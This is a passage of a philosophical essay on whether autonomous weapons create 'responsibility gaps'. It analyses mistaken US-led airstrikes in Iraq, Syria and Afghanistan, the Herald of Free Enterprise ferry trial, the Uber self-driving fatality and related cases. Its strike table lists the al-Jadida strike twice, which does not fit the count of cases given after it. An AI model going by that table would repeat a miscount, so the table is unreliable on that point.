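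If all such cases were blameless, most of the credible cases would be accidents, but such cases account for only about a tenth of the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged. Khan also argues that wider camera views or more drones could have prevented many of them. Drones were scarce because the coalition was carrying out so many strikes, and the officers who decided the number of strikes, unlike the operators, could change that.

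The deadliest strike that the military admitted in this campaign may also have been an accident. On 17 March 2017, American forces bombed a building in Mosul's al-Jadida district to kill two snipers on the roof. Explosives inside went off and the building collapsed. The strike killed 105 civilians, most of them sheltering on the lower floors. Investigators visited the site and concluded that the officer who approved the strike could not have predicted that civilians were there.

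That conclusion is open to doubt. Hathaway and Khan point out, when discussing other strikes, that the coalition and its partners had advised people in the area to shelter at home, where drone cameras were less likely to see them. An officer who knew of this advice had some reason to expect families indoors, even if he had no reason to expect the explosives.

Other mistakes look much less innocent. In February 2017, American forces were looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb in Mosul's Wadi Hajar neighbourhood. An air-support coordinator identified a car with covered windows as the bomb, although he saw no sign of armour. The strike killed Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife, their two children and three other people. The video showed bystanders, but nobody mentioned them in the messages exchanged before the strike.

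Planners sometimes had a specific warning. In March 2016, they saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in West Mosul. They decided that the children were only passing through and that bombing at night would keep them safe. One participant, who knew local customs about where children were allowed to play, disagreed and thought they lived in or near the compound. The strike killed 21 civilians, according to the New York Times. Whoever approved it after that meeting is in much the same position as the colonel who read that her drone confused buses with troop carriers.

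In early 2017, planners in Iraq were about to bomb a house where they believed ISIS fighters slept. Then they noticed three children on the roof. By the next day, they had added the children to the expected casualties and relabelled the house as a weapons factory. A factory was a more valuable target, so they could justify the increased casualty estimate without asking a higher authority. The strike killed twelve civilians. Reporters who visited found no sign of an ISIS target at the house, though fighters had been sleeping across the street.

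In some cases nobody can now find out who was responsible. The military received an allegation that a February 2017 strike on the Syrian town of al-Bab had killed 12 civilians. A reviewer found three coalition strikes in the area, but no video or message logs from any of them, and closed the case. If one of those strikes killed the twelve, somebody approved it and carried it out, but the surviving records don't show who.

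### How blame gets lost in a chain

A strike usually involves intelligence analysts, specialists who choose the weapons, a commander who approves the attack and a crew who carry it out. In June 2015, American planners prepared a night attack on an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, north of Baghdad, and the Dutch air force dropped the bombs. Car bombs in the factory exploded too, and military investigators found that as many as 70 civilians had died. The planners had expected no deaths and didn't know that displaced families were living in the surrounding industrial district.

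The Dutch would carry out a strike only if nobody expected it to kill civilians, so the American specialists spent hours adjusting the plan to reach an estimate of zero. Their chief told investigators that this was standard practice. Commanders wanted buildings completely destroyed but also wanted a low casualty estimate, so specialists would choose bombs with a smaller blast. This reduced the danger from the bombs themselves, but the estimates often did not account for explosives at the target.

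Hathaway and Khan describe how everyone involved in such a strike can believe that someone or something else is at fault. The specialist can think the commander forced him to produce an unrealistic figure, and the commander can think he relied on good information and stayed within the permitted limits. Everyone can also blame the lack of intelligence about the explosives.

People can be to blame even when they believe they are not, so this is not necessarily a responsibility gap. At Hawija, everybody knew the target was a factory full of explosives. A specialist who adjusts a plan until the model shows no deaths has reason to distrust the result, and so does a commander who keeps asking for a lower number. Both can fairly be blamed for relying on it.

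A responsibility gap would be more plausible if everyone had done their job with reasonable care and the harm had come only from how the jobs fitted together. Even then, somebody designed the procedure, and somebody could have changed it after seeing its results. Explosions of this kind caused nearly a third of the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged, so senior officers had plenty of warning.

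Hathaway, who wrote the article's reform proposals without Khan, argues that prosecuting more individuals won't prevent errors that come from a faulty system. She would rather stress states' legal duty to correct such systems. After Hawija, the Dutch defence minister tried to suppress the investigation's findings, and parliament held a special hearing when the attempt became known.

### Kunduz, 2015

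In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. General John Campbell told a Senate committee that his forces had hit the hospital by mistake, and President Obama called the charity's president to apologise.

Military investigators blamed human errors and equipment failures. They found that neither the crew nor the special forces who directed the attack from the ground knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 service members, but only administratively. Nobody faced criminal charges, because the Pentagon considered the attack unintentional and therefore not a war crime.

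Sixteen people did answer for Kunduz, even if the consequences they faced seem small for 42 deaths. People still dispute whether anyone should also have stood trial.

Hathaway and Khan argue that an unintentional killing can be a war crime. The International Committee of the Red Cross has said for decades that "wilful" killing includes reckless killing. In the case of Stanislav Galić, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The International Criminal Court has a stricter rule, but under its founding treaty that rule doesn't limit other international law. A different court could therefore have asked whether anybody at Kunduz saw a serious risk of hitting civilians and went ahead anyway, but there was no trial.

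### Baghuz, 2019

On 18 March 2019, ISIS fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, an American partner, near Baghuz in Syria, and the partner force asked for air support. The American ground commander received mistaken confirmation that there were no civilians in the area and authorised the strikes. An analyst asked on a secure chat system who had dropped the bomb, and another replied, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

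The unit that had ordered the strike also assessed the casualties, and the public didn't learn of the deaths until the New York Times reported them in 2021. Central Command then said the strikes had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It didn't classify another 60 dead as civilians, partly because, it said, women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. It found the bombing lawful and called any civilian deaths accidental.

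The ground commander may well be blameless, since he was told that the area was clear. If so, the people to question are whoever told him that and whoever should have checked. Khan reports that a secret unit called Talon Anvil carried out the strike, and that people who had worked with the unit said it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. If they are right, the false message was not the only cause of the deaths, and the officers who tolerated this conduct share the blame.

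### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American strike killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians. Officials first claimed that it had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives. They admitted the mistake after a New York Times investigation, but the Pentagon punished nobody.

According to Hathaway and Khan, the mistake happened because the people watching Ahmadi took each of several ordinary actions as evidence that he was planning an attack. They saw someone load a package gently into his car, the car stop at a Taliban checkpoint, and somebody later open a gate and close it behind him.

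It would be harsh to blame an analyst for any one of these conclusions. But people who already suspect someone tend to read whatever he does as proof, and Khan found this bias repeatedly in the files from Iraq and Syria. Captain Urban acknowledged that the bias was a real concern and mentioned the Kabul strike. By 2021, senior officers should have had a way to challenge such conclusions before a strike, so they seem more to blame than the analysts who watched the car.

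### Sorting the cases

The table sorts these twelve strikes by what seems the best description of each. These are judgements about the published evidence, not verdicts.

| Strike | Civilian deaths | Who could fairly be asked to answer | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawija, June 2015 | Up to 70 | Those who produced and relied on the estimate of zero | Enforcement gap |
| Kunduz, October 2015 | 42 | Those who failed to identify the hospital | Enforcement gap, partly closed by discipline |
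| West Mosul, March 2016 | 21 | Those who went ahead despite the warning about children | Enforcement gap |
| Tokhar, July 2016 | More than 120 | Those who failed to notice the villagers | Enforcement gap |
| Zerai, January 2017 | 16 | Those who chose the wrong houses | Enforcement gap |
| House in Iraq, early 2017 | 12 | Those who relabelled it as a factory | Enforcement gap |
| al-Bab, February 2017 | 12 alleged | Unknown | Unknown person |
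| Wadi Hajar, February 2017 | 7 | The coordinator and the officer who approved the strike | Enforcement gap |
| al-Jadida, March 2017 | 105 | The officer who approved the strike | Blameless accident, if the investigators were right |
| al-Jadida, March 2017 | 105 | The officer who approved the strike | Blameless accident, if the investigators were right |
| Baghuz, March 2019 | 4 admitted, 60 other dead unclassified | Those who wrongly reported that the area was clear | Enforcement gap |
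| Kabul, August 2021 | 10 | Senior officers who failed to guard against a known bias | Enforcement gap |

That makes nine enforcement gaps, two blameless accidents, one unknown person and no responsibility gaps. Tokhar, Zerai and Kabul are the least certain of the nine, because each was a blameless accident if reasonable care wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The totals don't show how common each situation is, because Khan and Hathaway picked many of these strikes to illustrate failures.

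The absence of responsibility gaps is less surprising than it may seem, because when humans wrongfully choose a target, someone has usually been careless or worse. If no one has, the death generally looks like an accident.

So wrongful deaths for which nobody is made to answer are common in war, and the first premise of the reply is true to that extent. But these cases don't show that war already produces wrongful deaths for which nobody could fairly be made to answer. Heller could cite the accidents too, but then his examples would include deaths in which nobody did anything wrong.

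### Mostly one country's own files

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from the military's own files. The newspaper had received less than half of the assessments, which cover only one campaign and leave out deaths that nobody reported. In the published version of their article, *“Mistakes” In War*, Hathaway and Khan say the American system did too little to learn from its mistakes "during the period examined", which leaves open whether it has improved since.

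Hathaway and Khan chose the United States partly because they could get its records. Armies that release nothing may have done better or much worse. In a rare conviction elsewhere, a Dutch court in 2022 found three men guilty of murder over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which pro-Russian separatists shot down over Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The people who fired the missile probably thought they were aiming at a military aircraft, but under Dutch law such a mistake was no defence to murder. The court tried the men in their absence, so it could say who was responsible but could not punish them.

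None of these studies covers the wars of 2025 and 2026. The American campaign against Iran would be an especially useful test because American forces claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets there in a single day. Khan links many of the deaths in Iraq and Syria to the speed of the bombing and the shortage of drones to watch for civilians.

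## Deaths outside war for which no one answers

The first premise of the existing-practice reply also covers deaths outside war, including those caused by ferry disasters, collapsed bridges, dangerous drugs and self-driving cars. Courts often convict nobody for these deaths. They support the reply only to the extent that they resemble killings by autonomous weapons, so it matters whether anyone decided that somebody should die, and whether people accepted the lack of accountability or tried to change it.

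### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The sea flooded in and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin.

He was not the only one at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that nobody checked the doors, the ship was unstable, and its designers hadn't fitted a light to warn the captain. Captains had asked the company for such a light, and managers had refused. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with open doors in 1983, also because a man was asleep. The public inquiry called the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness", as quoted in The Independent's *When Tragedy Strikes, Who Is to Blame?*

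The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, while writing about government officials. The handbook chapter uses the Herald as an example. None of the people responsible for the sinking had decided that any passenger should die, and it is hard to work out how much of the sinking was due to each of them.

### The trial

An inquest jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. In 1989, prosecutors charged the ship's owner, P&O European Ferries, and seven people, from the assistant bosun up to directors, with manslaughter. The company argued that only a human being could commit that crime. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, disagreed. Douglas's *Master or Servant* cites the case for the principle that a corporation could be convicted of manslaughter.

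The trial collapsed in 1990, after 27 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the prosecution had alleged an "obvious" risk that the ship would sail with its doors open and capsize. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," said Turner, the judge. He ruled that there wasn't enough evidence to convict the company or five of the seven people charged, including the captain, David Lewry. Prosecutors then dropped the charges against the other two, the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

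Lewry's lawyer said that the company's procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a captain who assumes that the doors are shut unless told otherwise will be right as long as the man who shuts them is awake. Managers had good reason to see this after the incident in 1983 and could be to blame for not seeing it, so the Herald case looks like an enforcement gap.

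### Changing the law on companies

Under English law at the time, a jury could convict a company of manslaughter only if one person senior enough to count as its "controlling mind" was also guilty. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that, in practice, only a few directors and senior managers count. Spreading decisions more widely therefore made a company harder to convict.

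A small company had no such protection. In 1993, four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. According to Godalming College's *History of corporate manslaughter*, Peter Kite owned the company that ran the activity centre and was directly in charge of it. A court jailed him and fined the company £60,000.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on changing the law, took up the problem in *Involuntary Manslaughter* (1996). The Independent reported that it proposed an offence of "corporate killing", with unlimited fines and orders to correct whatever had caused the deaths. The government later agreed that the law needed "radical reform", according to UK parliamentary records. But the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act came into force only in April 2008, 21 years after the sinking. It allows a jury to convict an organisation without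 finding any one manager guilty, if the way its senior managers ran things was a substantial part of a gross breach of its duty of care.

Convictions have still been hard to get. The first case against a National Health Service trust collapsed when the judge found no case to answer (Dyer, 2016, *First case of corporate manslaughter against NHS trust collapses*). After an explosion at a wood mill killed four workers, the company that ran it was acquitted because the courts couldn't rule out an innocent cause (Pinsent Masons, *Acquittals highlight high bar to UK corporate manslaughter prosecution*). The Act does apply to police forces and various government departments (*Piercing the Corporate Veil*), but Parliament excluded the Ministry of Defence's combat operations.

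The families of the Herald's victims had pressed for such a law. Spooner (1995) writes that their association left compensation claims to individuals and their lawyers, and campaigned for safer ferries and changes to corporate liability. This suggests that money alone would not have satisfied the families. They and the legislators who eventually changed the law believed that someone should answer for the deaths.

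### Whether a group can be guilty when no member is

A jury that convicts a company without convicting anyone in it seems to say that the company did something wrong that none of its members did. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this can be true and uses the Herald as an example. He argues that a group can make its own decisions, because its procedures can lead to a result its members don't support.

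Suppose three directors must decide whether a ferry should sail. Under the company's rules, they vote on three questions, and the ferry sails if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Is the ship sound? | Is the crew ready? | Is the forecast good? | Should the ferry sail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
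| The board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every director thinks the ferry should stay in port, but the board sends it out. If it sinks, each director can truthfully say they were against sailing.

Other philosophers, including Seumas Miller, think a group's responsibility is only the responsibility its members share. They could reply that the directors should have stopped when they saw that following the rules would mean launching a ferry they all thought unsafe. If the rules kept them from seeing each other's votes, whoever wrote the rules was careless. It is quite hard to invent a case in which a group is clearly guilty but nobody in it has been even slightly negligent.

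Pettit's better argument is based on the size of the harm. Ten people might each make a small mistake that deserves a reprimand, and together sink a ship. Ten reprimands don't seem like enough blame for 193 deaths, and he thinks the company can bear the rest of the blame.

*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* offers a way to avoid part of this dispute. It argues that we should sometimes first work out what institutions must do and then derive individuals' duties from that, especially when individuals can't reasonably be expected to have all the information they need. A captain who can't see the bow doors from the bridge lacks such information, and the company is responsible for fitting an indicator light.

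A company can still be answerable, whoever is right about guilt. It can open its records, explain why it refused the light, and change how it runs its ships.

### Killing within a tolerance

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a death because everyone did what they should. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that this could be true when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian. A system's "tolerance level" is their term for how reliable it morally has to be, which depends on how useful the system is, what it would cost to make it safer, how much harm its failures would do, and who would be harmed.

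A bridge's tolerance level might include the heaviest lorry and the strongest earthquake it must withstand. If the bridge falls down because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If someone drives a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. But if a freak storm beyond the tolerance level brings down a soundly built bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths.

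A single failure doesn't show whether a drug is reliable enough. Mefloquine protects people from malaria but can cause hallucinations. Suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 should have them. If a patient named Andy hallucinates, regulators must find out how many others did before they can tell whether the drug exceeds that limit. If it doesn't, the company may owe Andy compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling a drug that does more good than harm.

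Simpson and Müller think an army could similarly be allowed to use a weapon that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 enemy fighters. Regulators would be to blame if they failed to set a standard, engineers if they failed to meet it, and officers if they used the weapon where it wasn't meant to be used. If they all did their jobs, nobody would be to blame for the civilian's death, although it would still be tragic and infringe the civilian's rights.

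### Whether civilians have accepted the risk

Drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, but civilians in an enemy country have not agreed to anything, and the army uses the weapon partly to protect its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller consider this objection and compare the situation to a world where only Toads have cars and everyone else has to walk. The pedestrians might reasonably say that if a Toad runs someone over, somebody is always to blame.

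They reply that civilians in a war are already in danger from human soldiers. If a council builds a dam above a valley that often floods, the villagers face a new risk that the dam will burst, but they are still better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

To work out when it is fair to redistribute risk, they imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. They compare four policies, the first two from the philosopher James Lenman.

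| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that others can be safer. Policy G is also unequal, but everyone is safer than before, so nobody has a good complaint unless H is possible. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like G, with the army's own soldiers in the group that faces no risk. They require the weapon to be less dangerous to civilians than an all-human army, and as safe for civilians as the technology allows.

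The civilians still haven't accepted anything. Simpson and Müller have shown at most that the civilians would have no good reason to refuse. Unlike the villagers below the dam, who can vote out their council if it skimps on safety, people in an enemy town have no vote over a foreign defence minister.

The first condition also needs to be stricter than a comparison of averages. Suppose a weapon kills half as many civilians as human soldiers do but often mistakes tractors for tanks. Farmers may then be in more danger than they were from the soldiers. For them this is policy F, so by Simpson and Müller's own reasoning the army shouldn't use the weapon near farms.

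Armies would also have to know how many civilians their soldiers wrongly kill. Bo points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Existing figures may be far too low, as the Pentagon's were for Iraq and Syria. Many of the deaths there also seem to have been avoidable. A careless army could meet the first condition with an error-prone weapon, and only the second condition would prevent this.

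An army can use the same weapon in many different places, whereas a bridge stays where it was built. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* observes that even a rifle is likely to jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. Tests of a weapon in one place may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in another. Simpson and Müller could answer that regulators should approve a weapon only for particular places. They expect the standard to be easiest to meet where there are few civilians, such as under water or in space.

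People accept that bridges and medicines sometimes kill without anyone being to blame, but they do so where officials inspect bridges and license drugs, and where someone who set the standard too low can be asked why. It isn't clear that they would accept such deaths from weapons as readily. Bo mentions medical studies in which people tolerated errors by artificial intelligence less than errors by humans. Bridges and medicines are also not meant to kill anyone, whereas whoever launches a weapon has already decided to kill and leaves to chance only whether civilians will be among the dead.

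### The nearest human

When automated systems fail, people often blame someone, though not always the right person. Bo relies on Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied aviation accidents. Elish found that as automated systems took over more of the flying, people still treated the pilot as responsible for the flight. When supposedly foolproof technology failed, they blamed the nearest human operator. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such an operator, after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers.

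On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Engineers had not designed the software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

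Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was supposed to watch the road but was looking down. The investigators gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works.

In 2019, a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No engineer or manager faced charges.

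Vasquez deserved some blame, because watching the road was her job. But Uber's managers chose to rely on one person staying alert for hours while the car drove itself. Bo uses the term "forced errors" for human mistakes that earlier decisions made inevitable. Vasquez's mistake wasn't inevitable, since another operator might have looked up, but it was easy to predict. If anyone escaped blame they deserved, it was probably someone higher up, and that would be an enforcement gap.

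Nobody decided that Herzberg should die, but the authorities still sought to hold someone responsible, so the case is a poor example of society tolerating a death for which no one answers. If anything, it suggests that people will want someone to blame when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, and that they may settle for whoever was closest to the weapon.

### The blank in the rifle

Firing squads sometimes hide who killed the prisoner. When Utah executed the murderer Ronnie Lee Gardner in 2010, five anonymous volunteers fired at him, one with a blank, so each could hope that he had fired the blank.

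Each man's hope that he had fired the blank was fairly small, since four of the five rifles held live rounds. The blank also makes less moral difference than it may seem to, because all five men agreed to shoot Gardner without knowing who had it. They made the same choice, even though one of them did him no harm.

Unlike the deaths on the Herald or in Tempe, Gardner's execution followed from a decision to kill a particular man. A jury sentenced him to death, and a judge signed the warrant. If the sentence was unjust, they are the people to ask about it, and learning which rifle held the blank would add very little.

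Utah accepted this uncertainty about the shooters because it was still clear who had imposed the sentence. The uncertainty isn't necessary, since South Carolina gave all three members of its firing squad live ammunition when it executed Brad Sigmon in 2025. If nobody could find out who had ordered an execution either, people would call it a death squad killing, and few would defend it.

### Killers too young to be fully responsible

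Simpson and Müller mention only briefly the killing outside war that most resembles Sparrow's case of the bomber. In 1993, two ten-year-old English boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller suppose that the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, and argue that, if so, nobody was fully morally responsible for his death.

Simpson and Müller deny that the same could be true of an autonomous weapon. An army arms the weapon and sends it out to kill, which the boys' parents didn't do with them. They think anyone who gives a dangerous task to something not fully competent to do it is responsible for what happens.

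Even so, James Bulger's death is a rare example of a deliberate, wrongful killing for which perhaps nobody was fully responsible. People did not tolerate it. A court convicted both boys of murder, and they spent eight years in custody. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that their trial had been unfair, partly because they were too young to take a proper part in it, but accepted that England could hold ten-year-olds criminally responsible.

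## Whether existing gaps are of the same kind, and whether they excuse new ones

Many people die wrongfully without anyone answering for it, but this supports the existing-practice reply only if these deaths are of the same kind as the ones autonomous weapons would cause, and if people are right to tolerate them.

### What could have turned out differently

In Mosul's Wadi Hajar neighbourhood in 2017, an air-support coordinator mistook a family's car for a car bomb although he saw no sign of armour, and the military's files record no disciplinary action. A prosecutor could have opened a case, or someone who had watched the video could have come forward. But if everyone who built and launched Sparrow's bomber had taken proper care, an inquiry into its attack could have unlimited time and money and still find nobody to blame.

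This possibility matters even when governments resist it. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in Zerai after years of questions from reporters, and a Dutch defence minister tried to suppress the findings about Hawija, presumably because they embarrassed someone.

### What an unenforced responsibility is worth

A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that the difference has no practical effect. If a careless pilot kills one man and a faultless machine kills another, neither family gets a culprit, an explanation or, usually, any money. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, makes a similar point about a different distinction. His critics had said that error is a built-in feature of AI. He replies that human errors may be only defects, but asks, "Does that matter to a dead civilian?"

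The American record of mistaken strikes without convictions strengthens this answer, because accountability that no court will ever enforce means little to the person who is owed it.

The defender could also appeal to Strawson's idea that our practices make people responsible. If nobody ever held pilots responsible for careless strikes, an enforcement gap might eventually turn into a responsibility gap. But resentment of a careless pilot can be fitting even if nobody in his own army ever feels it. Oimann and Tollon also found no author who both holds a Strawsonian view and believes that machines create responsibility gaps.

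The defender is right that punishment can't deter a pilot who knows nobody will punish him, whether or not he would deserve it. But the pilot still has a duty to look properly before he fires, and many pilots presumably take that duty seriously without expecting a trial.

Governments can also narrow an enforcement gap. Suppose that someone answers for one careless strike in 100. Better records and more independent investigators might raise that to 20 in 100. But if nobody was at fault, a court could not fairly punish anyone, however good the investigators are.

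### Human mistakes that leave nobody at fault

The defender's better argument is that some human mistakes also leave nobody to blame. Heller imagines children creeping up behind a soldier and playfully jabbing toy guns into his back. He spins round and shoots before he realises that they are children. In another example, a bombardier aims at a military base and an unexpected wind carries some of the bombs into a civilian area. Heller argues that no court could convict these men of a war crime, but it is also hard to see what they did wrong.

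Autonomous weapons would cause some deaths of exactly this kind. When a well-tested drone mistakes a tractor for a tank in an area that seemed empty of civilians, the death is an accident in the same sense as the deaths from the stray bombs. Deaths caused by carelessness would also be similar. A commander who ignores a bad test report is much like a planner who ignores a warning about children, and both may go unpunished.

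Existing and new gaps also look alike at the level of states. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues in the law of state responsibility.

So the premise that the deaths are of the same kind is true of fairly simple drones but not of Sparrow's bomber. A human pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be a war criminal, and armies have no familiar category of such killings for which nobody is to blame. The closest human examples are killings by young children and, perhaps, decisions by groups. Da Silva notes that philosophers also discuss responsibility gaps in governments and corporations, but a group that does wrong usually has at least one careless member.

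### What a blameless soldier can still say

A soldier who has made an honest mistake can do something that a drone can't, which is to explain himself to the family and apologise. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, gives a reason why this matters even when he isn't to blame. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and called it bad luck. Kiener thinks he owes the parents an answer, and calls this "strict moral answerability". On his account, people are answerable for a harm whenever:

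- they caused it or contributed to it; and
- they already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

The driver can answer the parents briefly, perhaps saying only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it. He can still escape blame by showing that he was careful, unlike under strict liability in law, where care is no defence.

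Kiener builds on John Gardner's argument that a reason we fail to act on persists as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least say sorry. The lorry driver can't undo the child's death, so the next best thing includes answering for it.

In one of Heller's examples, a soldier kills a small child because he mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade. On Kiener's view, the soldier owes the parents an account of what he saw. This seems right, and it gives some reason to think that a family can be slightly better off after a fatal accident caused by a human than after one caused by a machine.

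But Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than leaving families with nobody to ask. In one of his examples, an engineer has designed a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, and its owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The fog lifts for a moment, and the car accelerates and skids. Neither choice would have caused the crash without the other, and Kiener holds both people answerable. He would add testers, regulators and others who contributed. This abundance causes a problem of its own, because we can't in practice make everyone answer, and picking only some of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

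With a weapon, the choice need not be arbitrary, because the commander decided where and when to use it. Kiener also suggests that someone could volunteer, which would give others permission to single that person out. This would be a better use for Champagne and Tonkens's blank check than the one they proposed. Signing it wouldn't make a general guilty of anything, but it would tell the families of those killed whom to ask for an explanation.

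The soldier and the general could still explain different things. The soldier can describe what he took for a grenade and why he fired. If a drone made the same mistake, the general could explain why she trusted it, but nobody would have looked at the child and seen a threat. In practice, this difference may rarely help anyone, because families seldom get to question the people who fired. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the apology came from President Obama, who hadn't been on the gunship, and a president could apologize in the same way for a drone's mistake.

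Kiener goes further and doubts that we would still need blame if people answered for their part in this way, except where their answers revealed that someone was at fault. That is plausible for the lorry driver but much less so for Sparrow's bomber. The relatives of the surrendering soldiers might hear a dozen people truthfully explain that they had done their jobs well, and the killing would still be one we would call a war crime if a person had done it.

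### One death with one change at a time

Imaginary cases can show which feature of an autonomous weapon matters morally. In each, a weapon kills a farmer driving his tractor along a track near the front at dawn. The army has good reason to think all civilians have left.

In the simplest case, a soldier is guarding a track with a missile launcher. Through the mist he sees what looks like an armoured vehicle. He checks with headquarters, hears there are no civilians in the area, and fires, killing a farmer. He isn't to blame, and he can tell the farmer's widow what he saw.

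Now suppose several soldiers were guarding the track and the army has lost the file that says which of them fired. The killing is the same, and the soldier who fired still owes the widow an answer, but she doesn't know whom to ask. He might come forward, or the file might turn up. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes the name "epistemic responsibility gap" for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and separates it from problems about who had control. The distinction is sensible in this case because better record-keeping could have prevented the difficulty. The loss of the file would also have protected the soldier if he had been careless.

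Next, suppose the army has kept its files, but an anti-vehicle mine kills the farmer. An officer laid it the night before, acting on the same information that headquarters gave the soldier. He isn't to blame either, and he can explain why he put it there. But nobody looked at the tractor and took it for an armoured vehicle.

If we replace the mine with a drone that hunts for armoured vehicles and has done well in tests, the drone's software wrongly classifies the tractor as a target. Nobody made any such judgement about the mine's victim, but the drone is no worse than the mine as far as blame is concerned. The farmer may even have been safer with the drone, because it would not attack most tractors, while the mine would go off under almost any heavy vehicle. Anyone who objects to the drone because nobody is to blame for the farmer's death should object to the mine as well. The international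 ban on anti-personnel mines doesn't cover mines designed for vehicles, which suggests that the governments behind it were worried mainly about civilians stepping on mines, and less about who would answer for the deaths.

Finally, suppose the drone is as sophisticated as Sparrow's bomber. It recognises the man as a farmer and kills him anyway, to frighten the next village. Its designers and commander were as careful as everyone in the other cases. This is the only case with a responsibility gap, because a soldier who did the same thing would be a murderer.

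| What killed the farmer | Who is to blame if everyone was careful? | Who might be to blame if someone was careless? | What can his widow find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier | Nobody, because it was an accident | The soldier | What he saw and why he fired |
| A soldier whose file the army lost | Nobody, because it was an accident | The soldier, if anyone could identify him | Very little, unless he comes forward |
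| A mine | Nobody, because it was an accident | The officer who laid it | Why he put it there |
| A drone that mistook the tractor for a target | Nobody, because it was an accident | The commander, or whoever tested the drone | Why the commander trusted it, and perhaps what it recorded |
| A drone that knew he was a farmer | Nobody, although the killing was wrongful | The commander or the designers | Why they trusted it |

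Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, would probably reject the last row, since he thinks some human is almost always obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. If he is right, there is almost no gap to excuse, so defenders of autonomous weapons hardly need to reply that killing without an accountable person already happens.

### Three uses of the reply

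People who point out that deaths with no accountable person are already common may be making any of three claims, each of which would prove something different: that critics are inconsistent, that the existing gaps are justified, or that nobody can avoid them.

The charge of inconsistency proves the least. A woman who shrugs at a pilot's careless strike but is outraged when a drone's commander is equally careless should change one of her opinions, but she could do that by becoming angrier about pilots. Her inconsistency doesn't make her objection to the drone strike wrong, just as a doctor's own smoking doesn't make his advice to stop smoking wrong. The charge also has no force against critics who already condemn both.

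If existing gaps are justified, new ones of the same kind might be justified too. Heller quotes Vincent Müller, who thinks that a principle allowing no responsibility gaps is "untenable in practice". He is right if accidents count as gaps, because an army that could never risk the wind blowing a shell off course couldn't fight even in self-defence. But the justification has to apply to the new weapon too. People put up with stray shells partly because a country under attack may have no better way to defend itself. If it could stop the attacker's tanks with missiles whose operators choose the targets, it would need some other reason to use an autonomous drone.

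Most of the enforcement gaps are also hard to justify. A country can defend itself without letting off planners who relabel a house with children on its roof as a weapons factory.

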